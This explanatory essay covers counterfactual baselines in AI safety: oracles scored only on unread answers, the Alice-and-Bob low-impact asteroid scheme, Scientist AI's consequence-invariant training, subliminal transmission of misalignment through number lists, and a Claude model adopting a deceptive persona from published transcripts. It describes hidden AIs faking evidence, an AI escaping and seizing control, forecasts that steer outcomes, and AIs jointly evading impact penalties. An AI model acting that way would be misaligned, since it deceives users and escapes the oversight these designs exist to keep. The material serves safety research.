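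The user also can't simply set "no powerful AI" by hand, as in a causal model. The user can only give the predictor observations, such as news reports of the disaster, and let it infer what kind of world would produce them. Suppose the predictor thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a malicious AI already exists in secret and would fake whatever reports the user asks about. If the reports would otherwise have a probability of 1 in 100, the predictor's probability for the hidden AI rises to about 9%. If they would otherwise have a probability of 1 in 10,000, it rises to

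0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91.

Asking the predictor to suppose that AI is absent can therefore lead it to predict as if AI were in control. Asking about the past, when a hidden AI was less likely, reduces this risk. But a model that has information about its own existence might treat its creation as a fixed fact and predict histories that lead to it.

The argument concerns safe prediction. Other claims about an AI's effects don't necessarily require comparison with a world without any powerful AI. That world is a sensible baseline for judging the effects of AI as a whole, but using it to judge a single product would credit that product with work its rivals would have done anyway.

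### Alice, Bob and the asteroid

In the last case, two AIs each suppose the other absent while both are running. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a way for low-impact AIs to achieve something large. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it if someone supplied the correct horizontal and vertical coordinates. An AI penalized for changing the world wouldn't aim the laser, because saving the Earth is an enormous change.

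They therefore divide the job between two AIs. Alice gives the horizontal coordinate but cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds, the laser misses because it has no vertical coordinate, so giving the correct horizontal coordinate changes almost nothing, and Alice can do it without a significant penalty. Bob does the same with the vertical coordinate. If each AI has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to start, there is a 99.8% chance that both are on and the laser hits the asteroid.

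The credit each AI gets for saving the Earth depends heavily on what is absent. Removing either AI from the actual world makes the laser miss, so removing them one at a time gives each full credit. The Shapley value gives each half. Each AI's own measure leaves out the other AI, and by that measure it has almost no impact.

The arrangement is meant to stay safe because most harmful acts don't need both AIs. If Alice escaped and took over the world, that would be a huge change even with Bob off, so the penalty would apply. But neither penalty covers an effect that needs both AIs, even an unwanted one. If the same two coordinates also sent the beam through a space station, neither penalty would include the damage.

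The arrangement fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other, because Alice has to act as though Bob were off while watching Bob move. Like the predictor with its improbable news reports, Alice then needs a strange explanation for what it sees, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect Alice's behaviour to become undefined.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider letting each AI work out a general idea of low impact while supposing the other is off, and then build a helper that follows this idea in the real world. But many ideas fit the supposed world equally well. For example, the rule "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" describes a low impact as long as the other AI is off. People can see that this rule is perverse, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude all such rules formally.

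They also warn that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together without anyone planning it. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce, though they call this a patch for one specific problem. This indifference may stop the AIs from deliberately relying on one another, but it can't guarantee that their combined impact will be small. Alice and Bob are already nearly indifferent to what happens when the other is on, and together they still move an asteroid.

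## Must past outputs and effects on developers be removed too?

Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each act as if the other were off. A predictor can also act as if its own answer were missing, to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe such a design for an oracle, an AI that does nothing but answer questions. Their oracle earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. A random event E occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

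R = I_E S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E occurs and 0 if it doesn't, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)². The oracle does best by answering E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

They trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. Even with perfect training, the companies would earn 30% more than the public forecasts.

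Here the answer is sometimes really erased, so the oracle can learn from what happens without it. But if the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone still has to test the treatment when the answer is erased. In Holtman's version, erasures occur only in the model that the AI uses for planning, so users never lose an answer. However, this leaves no real erasures to check that model against.

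### How much of the predictor is missing

Hiding one answer removes very little. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. If the original oracle predicts that they will, its forecast may describe a world in which people read the other oracle's answer. If that answer is 6, the original oracle should predict a profit of 7.8, although its users wanted to know what the profit would be without any forecast.

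One could also suppose that nobody had ever read the predictor's answers, or that the predictor had never existed. The company would earn 6 if nobody read this year's forecast. Suppose 1 of this comes from a factory that investors financed after reading last year's forecast, and the predictor's data centre adds 0.5 to the company's electricity bill.

| World | What is missing | Profit |
|---|---|---|
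| Investors read a forecast of 6 | Nothing | 7.8 |
| Nobody reads this forecast | One answer | 6 |
| Nobody ever read a forecast | All the answers, and the factory | 5 |
| The predictor never existed | The answers, the factory and the data centre | 5.5 |

As with the bugs at the invented software firm, removing more of the system can move the result in either direction.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues gave a more general version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Users could ask it how likely an event is on the assumption that its answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes the answer immediately. This assumption may be false, but it must not contradict the system's training data. The reason lies in the definition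 of conditional probability:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

If B contradicts the data, P(B) and P(A and B) are both zero, so P(A and B)/P(B) is 0/0. Any answer then satisfies the training objective equally well, and according to the paper, a hidden goal could influence which one the system gives.

Suppose the training data include news reports about investors who followed the predictor's forecasts last year. "Nobody ever read a forecast" and "the predictor never existed" both contradict those reports, but "nobody will read this forecast" does not. It is therefore safest to suppose that as little as possible is absent. A scenario that is very unlikely but doesn't contradict the data still has a well-defined answer. However, that answer may describe a world in which a hidden AI has faked the evidence, as Hubinger and colleagues found when they considered removing all powerful AI.

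As well as relying on the supposed world, the 2025 paper suggests using a separate copy of the system to judge whether releasing an answer would cause harm. That copy has to consider what happens when people do read the answer.

### A forecast for a slightly different world

A critic on an online forum objected that a predictor ignoring its own existence describes a slightly different world. In that world, its chips and power are used for something else, and the scientists at its lab are doing something else. The critic thought this would affect the economy and the weather, although the economic effects might even out.

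This is a good objection to supposing that the predictor never existed, but it doesn't apply to supposing that nobody reads one answer. The chips, the power station and the scientists would all still be there. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mostly supposes the second. But for a system that helps to design experiments, the paper also suggests treating its computations as external to the hypothetical world, so that the system doesn't plan to tamper with the results. If this means leaving out the computer as well, the objection applies.

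The critic also pointed out that people want forecasts so they can act on them, and that a forecast for a world in which nobody acts will be less accurate. This applies even if only one answer is missing, as the 26 companies illustrate. How much it matters depends on the question, since publishing a forecast may well change a share price but won't change whether two chemicals react.

Another worry was that the predictor might pass information to itself, perhaps unknowingly, through effects on the world that later end up in its training data. Hiding its current answer does not remove the information that its earlier answers have already left in the world.

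### Restricting what trains the predictor

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop Scientist AI further with what they call consequence-invariant training. Rather than asking the predictor to imagine its own absence, they restrict what can influence its training. Training uses a fixed dataset, and its target is

P_n(·) = P₀(· | D_n),

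where P₀ gives the probabilities before any data and D_n is the set of n observations. Nothing in the training may reward a predictor, or select it over another, because of what happens when people receive its answers.

Suppose a company releases two versions of a predictor that fit the existing data equally well, then keeps the one whose forecasts come true more often. That version may do better only because more people act on its forecasts, in which case the company is selecting for influence. Under consequence-invariant training, developers may not choose between versions this way. They may record what happened after the release, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

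Bengio and colleagues also express the idea as a symmetry. Imagine relabelling the possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. The training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In one of their examples, a number moves left or right one step at a time, and the published forecast affects the direction. The relabelling swaps left and right. If b(z) is how strongly the forecast leans to the right when the number is at z, a predictor with this symmetry satisfies

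b(−z) = −b(z).

A predictor that steered the number towards 5 would break the rule, because it would have to push the number to the right from both 3 and −3. But the rule allows a predictor to steer the number towards 0, which means pushing it to the left from 3 and to the right from −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

The predictor doesn't have to pretend that nobody reads its answers. It treats a published forecast as an intervention, and the software around it looks for a forecast that will still be correct after publication:

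q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Here Q is the predictor's probability for y given x, and Q̃ is the published forecast. The fictional companies are a simple analogue, with profits instead of probabilities. For the company that would earn 6 without a forecast, an accurate forecast q must satisfy q = 4.2 + 0.6q, so q is 10.5. If the predictor publishes 10.5, the company earns 10.5, which is 4.5 more than it would have earned, so an accurate forecast can still influence the outcome.

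Some questions have more than one answer that could prove correct once given. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run that makes it fail, while a forecast that it will survive may keep depositors calm. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to explicit criteria that people can audit and that can favour the safer forecast.

Under the proposal, developers can train the predictor without working out what would have happened if it had never existed. They do have to know which signals enter the training. The formal symmetry is harder to check, and Bengio and colleagues admit that it is difficult to certify from a predictor's behaviour alone.

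The need for a baseline returns when the system is in use. A guardrail estimates how much an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. If the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the increase is

ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.70.

Each answer is again compared with a world in which only that answer is missing. If earlier answers have already raised the chance of harm to 2%, a new answer that leaves it at 2% scores zero. Bengio and colleagues also limit how much the deployment as a whole may increase risk, because they are concerned with harms that require many coordinated errors. Measuring that increase also requires a baseline.

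The restriction also doesn't stop one training run from affecting the next. If people act on a forecast, the results may enter the next dataset. Bengio and colleagues answer that the current run doesn't reward a predictor for influencing future data. This removes an incentive, but the influence can still occur, and experience with other AI systems suggests it can be hard to detect.

### What earlier models leave in later ones

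Developers often train one model on text that another has produced. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, tested whether such text can pass on a trait it never mentions. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out everything but the numbers and punctuation, they trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher that had no favourite animal didn't have this effect.

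Harmful traits passed on in the same way. Another teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but about 10% of its student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for control students. When a student was trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead, about 8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for controls.

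This happened only if the teacher and student had the same starting model or closely matched ones. According to Nature Asia's summary, traits such as a favourite animal are simplistic. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In the open models they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when it was empty.

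The title of that paper may be too strong. In their main experiments, Cloud and colleagues used models that OpenAI fine-tunes by undisclosed methods, and they also found the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Still, Nief and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume that every model trained on another's output inherits the other's character.

When the effect occurs, deleting the teacher afterwards leaves the trait in the student. To suppose the teacher's influence absent, we have to imagine a different student and decide what it would have trained on instead. In the misalignment experiment, the researchers compared the student with one trained on a well-behaved teacher's numbers and with the original model, which had not been trained on numbers. Both comparisons gave similar results, so the choice of replacement made little difference in this experiment.

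OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which the company unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the metaphors also spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

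OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had it, but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did at the time, because GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause. Removing the personality therefore came too late for GPT-5.5, but if OpenAI had never trained the personality, much of the habit would probably have been prevented. OpenAI didn't train a model without the reused outputs to test this, so nobody knows how much of the increase they explain.

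Published research can also end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released transcripts from experiments in which an AI behaved deceptively. According to the company's report on Claude Opus 4, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, an early version of the model sometimes adopted the persona of that deceptive AI. Anthropic thought this was probably because the model had trained on the transcripts.

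The company's remedy, which Willison also quotes, was to train the model to respond to prompts from the research as Claude Sonnet 3.7 would. The transcripts had not influenced that earlier model, so it served as a stand-in for Opus 4 in a world where nobody had published them. The stand-in was imperfect because the two models differ in many other ways. The remedy removed most of the behaviour, but not all.

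Anthropic also began to put machine-readable markers in the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can exclude those transcripts from future training data. The markers can't remove what a model has already learned. A forum commenter noted that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 still hallucinated instructions from the transcripts, and suggested that they did so because Opus 4.6 shared a base model with Opus 4.

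### Words and working habits

People also pick up habits from AI. ChatGPT's early models used some words, such as "delve", much more than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for these words in 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted speech.

The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by building a synthetic control, a weighted average of the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend as "delve" before ChatGPT came out. They matched words by frequency rather than meaning because ChatGPT probably also affected the use of synonyms. If it had made people say "explore" less often, for example, including "explore" in the control would have exaggerated the rise of "delve".

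Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was about 44% higher than in the synthetic control, with an interval from 22% to 63%. By the last six months of the data, it had fallen to 15% below the control. The fall coincided with growing public awareness that "delve" was typical of chatbots. If people started avoiding the word for that reason, ChatGPT made it first more common and then less, so whether the effect is positive or negative depends on when one measures it. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common.

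Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. The experiment shows that the habit can outlast the conversation, but not that it lasts for months.

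If every chatbot stopped today, people would still have the words they had picked up from them. Anna has this kind of absence in mind. Piotr means a world in which ChatGPT never came out, which is what the synthetic control estimates. The estimate's accuracy depends on ChatGPT having had little effect on the words in the control.

In METR's second experiment with programmers, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, the developers' habit of using AI made it hard to observe how they would work without it. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some of the developers' reluctance to take part may have been due to METR cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

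Some developers also told METR that they attempted different kinds of tasks now that they had AI agents. They might never have started some of those tasks in a world without AI. METR is considering an experiment that would assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Participants could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but those working without AI would still have the habits they formed while using it. To study Piotr's world, METR would need developers who had never used AI, and they might differ from the others in many ways.

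AI can also change how people divide their time. A later analysis by METR (2026) begins with an eightfold increase in the amount of code that contributors at Anthropic produce. It relates this increase, M, to the speed-up in coding, g, and the overall gain in productivity, U:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1),

where σ measures how easily code can take the place of other work. If σ is 2, a fourfold speed-up in coding and a doubling of overall productivity are enough to produce eight times as much code, because 4²/2 = 8. In this example, researchers who once spent a third of their time on code now spend two-thirds of it that way.

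If the AI disappeared overnight and these researchers kept to their new schedule, they would write twice as much code as they did before AI but do only half as much of everything else. They would probably change their schedule soon. A comparison made in the first week would reflect both the loss of the AI and the effect of a schedule that only makes sense with AI.

### Orders to delete a model

When a company trains a model on data it had no right to use, regulators must decide how much to remove. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, has ordered several companies to delete both the data and the resulting models. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, covered the data and any algorithms or equations that originated "in whole or in part" from it.

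The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, required the company to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with users' biometric information. A 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, required the company to delete the images it had collected and the models derived from them, and also to tell third parties to do the same.

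These orders go much further than Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, which left the weights intact. It is less clear whether they would cover a student model trained only on a forbidden model's outputs. The student would never have received a photograph, but one could argue that it still derived partly from the photographs. Inspecting its training data might not settle the matter, since the student's data in the owl experiment contained only numbers.

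Even on the broadest reading, deleting a model now is different from its never having existed. According to the FTC, Rite Aid's staff had followed and searched customers whom the system had wrongly identified, and deleting the system couldn't undo those searches. Everalbum had used its face-recognition technology to build services for corporate customers. Deleting the models wouldn't erase what its engineers had learned by building them, so they could probably train a lawful replacement faster than a company starting from nothing. If Everalbum had never used the photos, it might not have had that head start or those customers.
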